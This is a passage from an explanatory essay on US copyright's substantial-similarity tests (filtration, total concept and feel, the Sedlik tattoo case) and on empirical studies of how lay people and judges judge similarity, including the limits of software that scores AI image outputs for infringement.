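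To decide what was fact, the judges looked outside the two works. They cited a 1983–84 aircraft yearbook for the F-14's wings. Paramount also had a report from a former Top Gun instructor, who said that the article portrayed the school accurately. The judges added that when an author presents something as fact, courts treat it as fact. This weakened the family's claim to the dialogue, which Yonay had presented as the actual words of real people.

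After this filtering, the article still contained a good deal of protected expression. Yonay had written that the plane's wings open "like an eagle's for landing" and that the base at night could pass for an old film set. He had also told the story out of order, with digressions into history. The film used none of this, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected".

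The family then argued that the film had copied Yonay's selection and arrangement, pointing to his focus on the pilots' personal backgrounds, their contradictory traits (fierce but playful, macho but sensitive), and the contrast between idyllic flying and violent dives. The judges held that these patterns were ideas, and that earlier authors had used them. They also considered the film's differences, such as its romance and the mission that takes up about a quarter of its running time. They accepted that a copyist is not excused by the parts he did not copy, but reasoned that the more events a film adds or drops, the less similar its plot is to the original.

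The family's expert was Henry Bean, a screenwriter and film professor. He had said there was "maybe nothing in" the article that copyright did not protect, and his report relied on likenesses such as the brass bell and the difficulty of the training. The trial judge excluded his testimony because he had not filtered out unprotected elements, and the appeals court agreed. Bean also found that both works share the theme of a hero who overcomes his limitations, which the judges noted goes back to Homer. A report from a program that counts every likeness would be open to the same objection about filtering.

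The family asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the lower courts had never considered whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar as a whole, and that the Ninth Circuit's test "invites courts to lose the forest for the trees". Paramount replied that the circuits' tests differed only semantically. According to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court turns away 'Top Gun: Maverick' copyright dispute* (2026), the justices declined the case on December 7. The denial leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. The family's objection has some force, because a judge who examines elements one at a time can miss a pattern, but it is weaker here because the patterns they identified were so general.

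### Style

Sobel notes that "style" can mean a whole genre such as pointillism, the habits of one artist, or the look of a single picture. He therefore thinks it is too simple to defend image generators, as people often do, by saying that they copy only style and that nobody can copyright a style. Copyright does not protect a genre, but he defines an artist's style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices, and courts do protect some combinations of choices.

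His main example is Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures (1987). Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover in which Manhattan is large and the rest of the world is a few marks on the horizon. A film poster imitated it, and the court ruled for Steinberg without a trial, calling style "one ingredient of 'expression'". The court listed the shared vantage point, the sparse detail in distant objects, the handwritten lettering and the treatment of the horizon. But the poster also had much the same subject as the cover, including the bird's-eye view over the edge of Manhattan, so the case is better evidence that style can contribute to infringement than that style alone is enough.

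A court's view of style can also affect how thick the protection is. In a 1978 case, a wildlife artist had sold the copyright in his painting of a cardinal and then painted another cardinal. The Third Circuit found no infringement and said that a painting of "photograph-like clarity" has only a weak copyright, because its expression is so close to its subject. Sobel objects that realism is also a style. Real cardinals don't appear flat and shadowless against pure white, but viewers are so used to this convention that they no longer notice it.

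Courts usually compare works one pair at a time, and this rule is the strongest obstacle to a claim over an artist's general style. In 2016 a New York trial court dismissed the artist Maya Hayuk's claim that a Starbucks campaign had taken the overall look of several of her paintings. Sobel answers that the rule has exceptions, as the character cases show, and that what counts as one "work" is flexible. The Second Circuit once treated 84 episodes of the television series *Seinfeld* as a single work when it judged a trivia book. Sobel imagines a painter who publishes 500 portraits in one volume, and a user who asks a generator for page 501. He thinks the painter could sue over the book if the result resembled the book but no single portrait. His example assumes that a reasonable jury could find the picture substantially similar to the book, and it does not show how often that would happen.

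In late 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert. The new images had different compositions, but to Sobel they shared meaningful aesthetic similarities with her work. Mengert said that the model had picked up some brush textures, colours and shapes but wasn't really mimicking her style. Asking for a picture "in the style of" a living artist is not infringement, and the result may share nothing that the artist owns. But calling a similarity "style" does not settle whether the picture infringes. Someone has to identify the choices that the pictures share and decide whether the artist owns that combination. This is difficult because image generators are good at reproducing similarities that people can see but can't easily describe.

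### What a program would need to know

A program that filtered the illustrator's fox automatically would need data on whether yellow raincoats are standard in pictures of animals in the rain, whether an earlier artist had drawn a patch like hers on the left sleeve, and whether that artist's copyright had expired. None of this is in the two image files. A larger collection of earlier pictures would help with some of it, but each answer is a legal ruling as well as a fact. The program would need a threshold for how common a feature must be before it counts as stock, and that threshold would vary by genre. For example, a brass bell in a bar is a fact in an article about Top Gun but could be an invention in a fantasy novel.

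The developer could not prepare the rulings once and store them with each source work. If the fox drawing has 20 separate features, there are more than a million ways to combine two or more of them. The program only has to rule on the combination that a particular output shares with the drawing, but that combination changes from one output to the next. It would also have to decide how thick the drawing's protection is before it could determine how much similarity is too much. Most works have never been the subject of a lawsuit, so there is no court decision to take these rulings from. *Copyright Regenerated* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2024) proposes using generative models for part of the job, measuring originality, but any such system would be predicting rulings that no court has made.

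## Comparing the works as an ordinary audience would

After setting aside the material that anyone may use, American courts decide whether the accused output took too much of the rest. They judge this as an ordinary member of the audience would, and many do not allow expert testimony at this step. The rule comes from a 1946 lawsuit over popular songs.

### Why the audience is the measure

The songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarising his music in hits such as "Begin the Beguine". The trial judge ended the case before trial, but in *Arnstein v. Porter* the Second Circuit revived it by two votes to one. Judge Jerome Frank separated copying in fact from unlawful appropriation. A jury could hear experts dissect the songs to decide whether Porter had copied, but dissection was irrelevant to whether the copying was unlawful, which jurors were to decide by the response of an ordinary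 lay listener.

Frank reasoned that a composer's copyright protects the money he can earn because the public likes his music, whatever other musicians think of it. The jury therefore had to decide whether Porter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had taken something belonging to Arnstein. A musicologist's opinion of the songs did not matter because musicologists were not the market. Frank thought a judge could keep tone-deaf people off the jury and could let musicians testify, but only to help jurors work out how lay listeners react.

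Judge Charles Clark dissented. He objected that jurors would use musical knowledge to find copying, then have to set it aside when deciding whether the copying was illegal. He also expected this procedure to encourage weak suits against successful songwriters. A jury later found for Porter.

Frank's argument works best for works the public buys directly. If listeners don't hear Arnstein's song in Porter's, they are unlikely to buy one in place of the other. But listeners can miss extensive copying, and a publisher who would have paid Arnstein for a licence might pay Porter instead. Many authors also sell mainly to specialists. Later courts dealt with some of these problems by changing who counts as the audience.

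### From greeting cards to "total concept and feel"

In *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970), the Ninth Circuit took its own approach to comparing works as a lay audience would. The cover of one Roth card showed a boy weeping on a curb beside the words "I miss you already", and the message inside was "and you haven't even left". United sold a card with the same words and a weeping man. The trial judge ruled for United because the phrases were too ordinary to protect. The appeals court agreed that many of the shared elements were unprotected on their own, but it compared the cards as a whole, including the artwork, the arrangement of the text and the association between the two, and found them the same "in total concept and feel".

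Judge Anthony Johnstone traces this history in his concurrence in the Miles Davis tattoo case. As Johnstone reads *Roth*, the phrase meant what courts now call selection and arrangement.

The phrase became part of a formal test in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television v. McDonald's* (1977). The plaintiffs had made *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show, and they claimed that a McDonald's advertising campaign with a character called Mayor McCheese copied it. The Ninth Circuit created its extrinsic and intrinsic tests in this case, but it divided the work between them differently from today:

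- **Extrinsic.** The court compared only the ideas of the two works, by listing specific features such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject and the setting.
- **Intrinsic.** The jury compared the expression of those ideas, by the response of an ordinary reasonable person.

McDonald's relied on differences in the characters' clothing, colours, features and mannerisms. The judges replied that an ordinary viewer, let alone a child, would not notice that one character wore a cummerbund and the other a diplomat's sash. They upheld the verdict because the advertisements had captured the show's total concept and feel.

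*Krofft* and *Arnstein* both allow expert testimony at the first step and exclude it at the second. But the first step in *Arnstein* settles whether the defendant copied at all, while both steps of the Ninth Circuit's *Krofft* test concern how similar the works are.

Over the next decade, judges began using the extrinsic test to compare theme and mood, which *Krofft* had left to the intrinsic test. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), a dispute over a script for the television series *The Equalizer*, the court acknowledged the change. It held that the extrinsic test was now an objective comparison of expression, covering nearly every feature that could be described concretely. This left the intrinsic test with only a subjective judgment that the court called "virtually devoid of analysis". The court kept the test anyway, reasoning that a judge was no better suited than a jury to make that judgment.

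*Roth* used "total concept and feel" to protect a work made up of ordinary parts. After *Shaw*, an objective comparison already covers combinations of ordinary parts, so jurors hear the phrase at a stage where they no longer have anything definite to apply it to.

### The tests in other circuits

The Second Circuit's best-known version of the audience standard comes from Learned Hand's opinion in the 1960 fabric case in which he called infringement decisions ad hoc. A design infringes if an ordinary observer who was not looking for differences would be "disposed to overlook them" and find the two designs equally appealing. This test suits dress fabric, which buyers don't examine closely. It works less well when a design's appeal comes partly from unprotected material, because the observer may be responding to that material.

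For such works the Second Circuit uses a "more discerning observer", who ignores the unprotected parts while comparing. In a 1991 case about a fabric printed with roses, the background came from the public domain, so similarity between the backgrounds did not count. The label is awkward because this observer is supposed to be a layperson yet has to know which parts of the pattern are in the public domain, knowledge that judges supply in practice.

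Other courts have chosen the observer to match the work's audience. William Dawson wrote a choral arrangement of the spiritual "Ezekiel Saw De Wheel" and sued over a later arrangement. In 1990 the Fourth Circuit held that when the intended audience has special expertise, the court should take that audience's point of view, and that choir directors, who choose the sheet music, might be such an audience. In 2001 the same court considered costumes that resembled Barney, the purple dinosaur from children's television. Adults rented the costumes, but the court held that young children's reactions mattered because Barney's value depended on that audience.

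A change of audience can make a court more or less likely to find substantial similarity. The *Krofft* judges thought that children would overlook small differences. In a 1988 dispute over two karate video games, the Ninth Circuit relied on a finding that buyers were knowledgeable and critical and were 17.5 years old on average. It concluded that a discerning boy of that age could not regard the games as substantially similar.

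The table outlines the main versions. Courts within a circuit do not always follow the same one, and most circuits have special rules for software.

| Circuit | Whose response counts | What that person compares |
|---|---|---|
| Second, most works | An ordinary observer | The two works as a whole |
| Second, works that mix protected and unprotected material | A "more discerning" ordinary observer | The works as a whole, ignoring the unprotected parts |
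| Fourth | The intended audience, where it differs from the general public | Total concept and feel, after an extrinsic comparison |
| Sixth | A lay observer, or the intended audience if it has special expertise | What remains after filtration, in which experts can help |
| Ninth | An ordinary reasonable observer, represented by the jury | Total concept and feel, after an extrinsic comparison |
| Tenth | An ordinary reasonable person | What remains after abstraction and filtration |

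All of these tests use some audience, and the circuits differ mainly over what they remove from the works before the audience compares them and who represents that audience. For software, the audience can be the people who buy or write programs. In 1986, the Third Circuit found the ordinary observer of little use for complex programs and let experts testify on the whole question of substantial similarity.

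A company that screens AI outputs with one threshold therefore applies one standard to several audiences. A generator might produce a picture book, a choral arrangement and a payroll program. The people whose responses matter are small children for the book, choir directors for the arrangement and software buyers for the program. The two files being compared do not identify the audience, but someone who knows how the output will be sold could supply that information.

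### When judges decide without a jury

Many cases never reach a jury, because a judge can compare the works and decide that only one outcome is reasonable. *Peter F. Gaito Architecture v. Simone Development* (2010) was about two designs for a residential development in New Rochelle, New York. The architects had attached the designs to their complaint, and the trial judge dismissed the case after looking at them. The Second Circuit affirmed, holding that a judge may do this if the works share only unprotected elements, or if no reasonable jury, properly instructed, could find them substantially similar. If the complaint describes the works inaccurately, the judge relies on the works instead.

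The Second Circuit also uses total concept and feel, but its judges can make that comparison themselves in a clear case. At summary judgment, Ninth Circuit judges can apply only the extrinsic test. Plaintiffs there have a harder time winning summary judgment than defendants do, because they must satisfy both the extrinsic and intrinsic tests, and *Shaw* prevents a judge from deciding the intrinsic test, which is purely subjective.

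The exception is *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017). Unicolors, a fabric company, sued over a dress with almost the same floral pattern as one it owned. The Ninth Circuit upheld summary judgment for Unicolors, reasoning that in exceptional cases the objective similarity can be so strong that no reasonable jury could find the works not substantially similar. Johnstone knows of no other published Ninth Circuit opinion that affirmed a plaintiff's win in this way. The two works were in the same medium and "overwhelmingly identical".

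Software is most likely to be useful in situations like these two cases. If an output reproduces most of a novel word for word, a program can document the match, and a judge might well decide that no jury is needed. A low similarity score is less reliable, because an output can take a character or a plot without sharing many words with the source work. The difficult outputs fall between these extremes, where reasonable jurors could disagree, and a court that sends such a case to trial does not usually explain how close it thinks the case is.

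### The Miles Davis tattoo

Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg shows what can happen when a plaintiff with strong evidence of copying has to persuade a jury on total concept and feel. Sedlik's portrait shows the trumpeter Miles Davis dimly lit against a black background, with his fingers over his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik arranged the fingers to represent a series of musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and directed his position and expression.

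In 2017 Von Drachenberg offered her friend Blake Farmer, a trumpet player, a free tattoo of Davis. Farmer sent her a digital file of Sedlik's photograph. He testified that he liked its simplicity, and that most other pictures showed Davis playing, which he did not think would suit an arm. Von Drachenberg traced a sketch from the photograph, turned it into a stencil and applied it to Farmer's arm. She then inked the image by hand, with the photograph beside her. Freehand shading made up 99% of the tattoo. Her shop advertised the result on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

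Before trial, the judge found that reasonable jurors could disagree about both the extrinsic and the intrinsic test. At the trial in January 2024, jurors examined the tattoo on Farmer's arm and considered ten works in all. They found that the tattoo, the sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar. Von Drachenberg conceded the similarity of the other four posts, which the jury found to be fair use.

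Sedlik asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, pointing out that the defence had offered no evidence that the works differed in concept and feel. The judge answered that the intrinsic test is meant to get an ordinary person's view without expert help. On the extrinsic test, she inferred that the jurors had found that Von Drachenberg copied only unprotected elements of the photograph. That is possible, but the jurors gave no reasons, and they may equally have thought that a tattoo did not feel like a photograph.

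On January 2, 2026, a panel of three appeals judges affirmed the verdict in an opinion that Murguia later vacated. Sedlik argued that the works shared a mood of melancholy and movement and therefore met the intrinsic test as a matter of law. The panel refused to second-guess the jury's application of that test. He also argued from *Unicolors* that the objective similarities were so overwhelming that the intrinsic test was unnecessary. The panel answered that *Unicolors* had allowed a judge to rule before trial, whereas reversing a completed verdict would replace the jurors' subjective view with the judges' own. Since the plaintiff must pass both tests, the panel did not reach the extrinsic one, and so did not decide how much protected expression the tattoo shared with the photograph.

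### The two concurrences

Two of the three judges agreed that circuit precedent required this result, and both wrote that the precedent was wrong. Each joined the other's opinion.

Judge Kim Wardlaw thought that the intrinsic test conflicts with the Copyright Act. The Act denies protection to any "concept", yet jurors compare the works' "total concept and feel". She quoted the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who found it strange that no court using the phrase had noticed the problem. She also cited the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*, which criticizes "feel" because it is hard to think of a vaguer word. A work's feel can come from parts that its author does not own. Wardlaw noted that the Supreme Court has never endorsed the test, and that in Feist, the telephone-directory case, it examined the protected elements closely and never mentioned an audience's impression.

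*Nimmer* also challenges *Arnstein* more directly, arguing that copyright is supposed to protect authors from having their work taken, whether or not the public notices. On this view, an audience's sense that two works are alike can be important evidence of infringement, but its failure to see a likeness is much weaker evidence against it. Wardlaw thought this failure was most likely when the works are in different media, because people untrained in either may miss similarities that analysis would make obvious. Frank would presumably have answered that a taking nobody notices costs the author little. That answer is weak for Sedlik, who earns money by licensing his photograph for uses that include new works based on it. He had issued one tattoo licence before, but charged nothing for it.

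Johnstone concentrated on the evidence, which showed that the tattoo shared with Sedlik's photograph Davis's finger pose, his expression, the hair surrounding his face, the pattern of light and shadow, and the viewer's angle and focus. Sedlik had arranged, encouraged, styled, lit or chosen each of these. Von Drachenberg admitted at trial that the features were "very similar". She had also altered the waves in the hair to suggest movement and left out the black background, some of the clothing and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes, but Johnstone thought these differences mattered little. Both judges would have found infringement if precedent had allowed it.

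In Johnstone's view, "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings." The trial judge had told the jurors earlier that copyright does not protect ideas or concepts, but their only instruction on the intrinsic test was that it was a holistic comparison of total concept and feel. The parties could not call experts to explain which similarities should count, and people's impressions of the same works can vary a good deal. Bruce Boyden, a law professor whom Johnstone quotes, describes the result as a panel of non-experts applying "an empty standard".

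Mistakes under such a standard can favour either side, but the Ninth Circuit corrects only those that favour plaintiffs because appeals are so lopsided. Johnstone wrote that the court had reversed infringement verdicts under the extrinsic test but had never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

### Defending the verdict

The third judge, Salvador Mendoza, joined neither concurrence. Several scholars wanted the court to affirm. Tushnet (2024), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, represented a group of professors supporting Von Drachenberg, and Sprigman and Van Houweling (2025) also supported her in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Christopher Sprigman and Molly Van Houweling*. Sprigman had previously co-written an article on how the test leaves jurors without guidance, which both concurring judges cited against the test. He could criticize the test and still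 want the court to affirm, because a flawed test can sometimes lead to the right result.

Good arguments support the jury's answer here. Nobody owns Miles Davis's face, and a realistic portrait by someone who never met him has to rely on photographs. Many of the similarities a viewer notices first come from Davis's own appearance. Von Drachenberg did nearly all the shading by hand, on a curved surface, and jurors who saw the arm were better placed to judge its overall effect than judges working from a reproduction. Frank's economic reasoning also helps her to some extent, since nobody who wanted Sedlik's print for a wall would have accepted the tattoo on Farmer's arm as a substitute. And if courts dropped the intrinsic test without replacing it, plaintiffs would have to clear only one hurdle instead of two.

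These arguments support the view that a reasonable jury could have found for Von Drachenberg more strongly than they support the intrinsic test as the way to reach that verdict. Someone who thinks the tattoo and the photograph share only Davis's features can reach the same verdict by filtering those features out, and an appeals court could then check the reasoning. The reply to the concurrences is harder to make for the finger pose because Sedlik arranged it, even though the fingers were Davis's.

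### The rehearing

On June 9, 2026, Chief Judge Murguia ordered the rehearing after a majority of the eligible active judges voted for it. The January opinion was vacated and is no longer precedent, and the concurrences were never precedent. *Krofft* and *Shaw* remain the law of the circuit in the meantime, and plaintiffs continue to lose jury trials there. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Affirms Verdict Clearing Shyamalan Of Infringement*, another panel in October upheld a verdict for Apple and the director M. Night Shyamalan, whom an independent filmmaker had accused of taking her work for the series *Servant*. She had challenged the jury instructions.

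Scholars also filed briefs with the larger panel. IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a webinar announcement from a policy institute at the University of Akron, lists one by Boyden and Zahr Said in support of neither party and one by a group of copyright scholars in support of Von Drachenberg. Johnstone's concurrence quotes Boyden's remark that nearly all copyright scholars think "total concept and feel" is a "horrible test". His neutral brief is another sign that the dispute over the test is separate from the dispute over the tattoo.

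The judges heard argument in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated November 1, lists the case as submitted and names eleven judges, apparently the panel, including Wardlaw but not Johnstone. No decision had appeared by early December. According to the list, an en banc court takes over the whole case, whatever issue prompted the rehearing. The judges could therefore abolish the intrinsic test, keep it with better instructions, or decide the case on another ground, such as fair use, and leave the test unchanged.

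### What dropping the intrinsic test would change for automated scoring

If the extrinsic comparison decided the whole issue, the largest change would be that jurors no longer had to set an expert's analysis aside at the second stage. The expert could explain to them what a program's score measured and why it bears on the similarity of protected expression. The trial judge could still exclude the testimony if it ignored filtration, as in the Top Gun case.

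Measurements might also let courts decide more cases before trial. A plaintiff could win summary judgment by showing undisputed, extensive copying of protected expression, without fitting her case into the narrow *Unicolors* exception. An appeals court could reverse a verdict of no infringement that the evidence could not support. Judges who decide these cases normally give written reasons, and developers would learn more from those reasons about which similarities count than they do from a jury's verdict.

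The comparison would still require filtration and facts that are not in the image files. The finger pose counted in Johnstone's comparison because Sedlik had arranged it. If Davis had chosen the pose himself and Sedlik had only photographed it, the claim to that feature would be weaker, though the photograph would look the same. A program that compared the two images point by point would not use the trial testimony. It would also register the missing background and the curve of the arm as large differences, although Johnstone gave such changes little weight. A better program could recognise the same pose on skin and on paper, but it still could not determine from the images who had thought of it.

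Johnstone still wants courts to defer to jurors' assessments, provided jurors get more guidance than the current instruction gives. Wardlaw would go further by treating unlawful appropriation largely as a legal question, but her approach still leaves people to decide whether the protected similarities are substantial. Neither judge proposed a numerical threshold.

The change would also not extend beyond the western states, and other circuits generally ask how an ordinary observer or the intended audience would see the works. HHR Art Law, a law firm's art-law site, suggests that abandoning or reworking the intrinsic test could realign the Ninth Circuit with other circuits, which is true to the extent that they give more weight to filtration or let judges review the whole comparison. But a company that offers an image generator nationwide could still face a New York judge who asks how an ordinary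 observer would see the output, or a Virginia court that asks how a child would see it.

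## How far people agree when they judge similarity

All of these tests leave the final judgment to a person, either a juror or a judge who decides what a reasonable juror could find. A program meant to reach the same answer has to predict that judgment, so its accuracy depends on how consistent such judgments are. Researchers have studied these judgments by showing pairs of works to lay people in experiments and by counting what judges did in written opinions.

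### Being told about copying or effort

Before jurors compare two works, they have usually heard how the author made hers and whether the defendant copied it. The law expects them to ignore this and compare only the works themselves. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can do that.

In their first experiment, 152 people recruited online rated eight pairs of images on a scale from 1 (least similar) to 7. The researchers told everyone to rely entirely on the works. They also told one group to assume that the maker of the second image had copied the first, and the other group to assume that the maker had not known about it. The average rating was 4.61 in the copying group and 4.28 in the other, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .009). The difference was clearest for two of the three pairs of rugs and almost absent for a pair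 labelled "American Gothic".

The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a 10-point scale. The researchers told all 493 participants that the second photograph was a copy and that a court could hold the copier liable if the two were substantially similar. They also told 352 of them that the original photographer had spent either ten minutes or two months designing and setting up the shot.

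| Rating of the same two photographs | Told "ten minutes" | Told "two months" |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.71 | 7.21 |
| Share rating them 1 to 5 | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| Share rating them 6 to 8 | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Share rating them 9 or 10 | 20.1% | 28.7% |

Under Feist, hard work earns no copyright protection, so the photographer's effort should have made no difference. The other 141 participants read either that sales of the original had fallen by over 60% or that they had not changed, and this had no effect on their ratings. After seeing this result, the researchers dropped the sales question and added participants to the effort question. Because they added participants after looking at early results, the effort finding is somewhat less secure than its p-value of .030 suggests.

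For anyone building a predictor, the spread of ratings within each column matters more than the difference between the columns. Everyone in the ten-minute group saw the same pictures and read the same words, but a quarter of them gave ratings in the lower half of the scale and a fifth gave ratings at or next to the top. Information about effort moved the average rating by only half a point.

Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people who know a work is a copy may look harder for similarities, or may want to punish the copier. The second explanation fits the effort result better, since both groups knew about the copying. The researchers accept that real jurors take more time, and that the volume of evidence at a trial could weaken the influence of any one fact. But they also think the effects could be larger at a trial, where jurors may meet a sympathetic author and a blatantly selfish copier.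 Participants rated similarity but did not decide whether it was substantial, so the experiments don't show how many verdicts would change.

Lawyers also point out alleged similarities to jurors. Lee and Moshirnia's *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?* describes an experiment on whether this makes people find substantial similarity more often. They hypothesize that it does. If so, they argue, courts are measuring the reaction of a "litigation audience" rather than that of ordinary listeners or viewers.

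### The same song performed differently

A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics) and one in the recording. In a suit over the composition, the performer's choice of tempo or instruments should not count. But most jurors can't read sheet music, so they listen to a performance. Jamie Lund, a law professor, tested the effects of this in 2011.

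*Music Copyright Project*, a web page about Lund's experiment, describes two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. One pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and "One of Those Love Songs". The other was "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", which a jury had found similar. Lund randomly assigned participants to hear each pair either in matching performances or in performances that differed in tempo, key, instrumentation and style. The compositions were the same in both versions.

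According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, 86% of those who heard matching performances of the Carey pair thought the songs substantially similar, while 85% of those who heard different performances thought they were not. The effect was weaker for "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", perhaps because those songs are nearly identical, so the performance mattered less. The Jotwell reviewer notes that the order in which people heard the songs might also explain it.

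A program that analyses only the notes has to give the same answer for both versions of the Carey pair, so its answer will differ from that of most listeners in one group or the other. A program that analyses the recordings might match listeners better, but only by reproducing their mistake.

### Labelling a picture as AI-made

Avery and Schuster (2025), in *AI Artists on the Stand*, asked a similar question about AI. They had 397 US residents read about a company that wanted advertising images in the style of a fictional painter, Jessica Cassatt. The company hired a human designer in one version and used an AI art generator in the other. Participants then saw Cassatt's painting beside the advertisement. The researchers used the same images for both versions and swapped which image they presented as the original for half of the participants. They also explained that copyright does not protect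 style.

Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement with the legal statements.

| Average answer | Told a human made it | Told AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| The images resemble each other | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would sue if I owned the original | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |

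The difference in plain resemblance was small enough to be chance, but the differences on the legal questions were not. People seem to have seen much the same likeness in the images but given it different legal weight. They also thought the AI image had taken less effort and was less ethical to make. If a generator is more likely than a designer to reproduce a picture it has seen, that would be a reason to suspect copying in fact, but it has no bearing on how similar the finished images are.

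Answers also varied widely within each group. The standard deviation for substantial similarity was about 1.8 points, while the groups' averages differed by 0.72. If the answers followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a randomly chosen person who had read about AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about six times in ten.

Avery and Schuster ran the study in July 2023 and got similar results that October, when they replaced the large company with a small business. In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia (2024) also found that people were more likely to see infringement, and less likely to see fair use, when they read that a work was AI-generated. According to the University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025), Avery has since found the same penalty in patent and trade secret disputes, and its cause remains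 unclear. Attitudes may have shifted since 2023, when image generators were newer to most people. If the penalty persists in real trials, a program trained on verdicts about human-made works would predict too few infringement findings against AI outputs.

### What judges' opinions can show

Researchers can also study court opinions, which, unlike surveys, come from real disputes. For *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) drew a random sample of cases from the legal database Westlaw and kept the 1,005 opinions from 1978 to 2020 that decided substantial similarity. At least two trained readers independently coded each opinion.

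Plaintiffs overwhelmingly won on copying in fact, but they won on unlawful appropriation a little under half the time. Asay found no dominant method for deciding unlawful appropriation, and judges typically combined several tests in one opinion. Judges also relied on experts more often for unlawful appropriation than for copying in fact, the opposite of what the leading cases prescribe.

The clearest pattern was that defendants overwhelmingly won when judges discussed the limits on copyright, such as the rule that nobody can own an idea, while plaintiffs won at about the same high rate when judges did not discuss them. Asay points out that judges may discuss these limits mostly in cases that defendants were going to win anyway, so the pattern may not mean that filtration decides cases.

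These opinions would make poor training data for a program that predicts jury verdicts. Nearly 47% concerned summary judgment and about 22% motions to dismiss, while only three came from jury trials, since judges rarely write opinions about verdicts. Parties also tend to settle clear cases. The win rate was near one half, as one would expect if most disputes that reach a decision are ones both sides thought they could win. A program that always predicted a win for the defendant would have been right slightly more than half the time.

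### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 100 people compare the same two pictures and 70 find them substantially similar. A score that always matches the majority's judgment would still differ from the judgment of the other 30. Measuring the pictures more precisely would not reduce that disagreement, because all 100 people saw the same pictures.

If a program gives one answer per pair, its highest possible accuracy on any pair is the share of people who chose the more common answer. Over many pairs, the limit is the average of those shares. If people split 95 to 5 on one pair, 70 to 30 on a second and 50 to 50 on a third, the program can agree with at most about 72% of the individual judgments. A developer can therefore report high accuracy by testing mostly on near-copies and unrelated works, where people hardly disagree, but that result is a poor guide to the program's accuracy on difficult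 pairs.

A program could predict people's answers more accurately if it knew something about the person judging. But in Avery and Schuster's main study, the AI label, age, gender, race and familiarity with AI and art together explained only about 7% of the variation in people's answers to the three legal questions. Some of the remaining variation came from the researchers' use of more than one set of images rather than from personal disagreement. Even so, knowing these facts would help a program only a little to predict one person's answer.

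A program could report "70%" instead of "similar". In the illustration, that figure would be exactly right and would help someone weighing a risk, but it would not identify the 30 people who disagree.

### From individuals to juries

Jurors in a federal civil case must reach a unanimous verdict unless the parties agree otherwise. If a court drew eight jurors at random from the population in the illustration, the chance that all eight would initially side with the plaintiff is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%, so about 94% of such juries would begin divided.

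The verdict then depends on how jurors persuade each other. If the larger side always won over the rest, the plaintiff would win about 81% of the time and the defendant about 6%, and the remaining juries would start tied four to four. Verdicts would then be more predictable than individual opinions. But a few stubborn jurors can prevent any verdict, and one persuasive juror can turn a majority around. Jurors' opinions are also less independent than the arithmetic assumes, because they have all heard the same lawyers and the same account of how the work was made. The experiments questioned people one at a time, so they reveal little about which effect is stronger. Testing a program against individual raters has the same limitation.

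### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Software might judge better than people even where people disagree. Doctors may disagree about an X-ray, but a biopsy can show which of them was right, and a program could learn to be right more often than any of them. Copying in fact is similar, because whether the fox picture derives from the illustrator's drawing does not depend on what jurors think.

Unlawful appropriation is different if, as *Arnstein* suggests, it consists in how an audience responds. A program then has nothing to detect beyond that response, and a score that doesn't match it is wrong.

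The standard for similarity cannot be whatever a particular jury happens to feel, because then a jury could properly find two compositions similar just because the same instruments played them. It has to be something like the response of an audience that follows its instructions, and nobody observes that directly. A program that learns from people's actual answers learns their biases too. Removing those biases requires deciding which influences are improper, and scholars disagree about that. Balganesh has argued that courts should openly treat similarity as a proxy for how wrongful the defendant's conduct was. On his view, some of what the experiments measured is a legitimate part of the judgment.

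Bartholomew argues in *Copyright and the Brain* that aesthetic reactions can be quantified and that they vary with the audience and the medium. If he is right, courts could eventually have better evidence of an audience's response than the impressions of eight jurors. But that evidence would come from measuring people rather than comparing two files.

Even a program that predicted every verdict correctly would not be deciding cases, just as a perfect opinion poll doesn't elect anyone. The illustrator would have no judgment against the man who posted the fox until a court entered one. The difference matters in practice because the parties at trial can present evidence, object to the jury instructions and appeal legal errors, while a perfect forecast would include every error the jury was going to make.

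A forecast also would not settle whether a trial is necessary. Before granting summary judgment, a judge would have to conclude that a jury finding no infringement would be unreasonable. A forecast that 95 juries out of 100 would find infringement does not establish that the other five would be unreasonable. The forecast would be more useful to a company deciding whether to release an output, or to parties negotiating a settlement, because they mainly want to know what a jury would probably do.

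## What courts have required of claims about AI outputs

Judges, not juries, have made the main rulings on AI outputs so far, most of them before trial. These rulings are therefore a better guide to what a plaintiff has to bring to court than to how much similarity is enough.

### Claims that every output infringes

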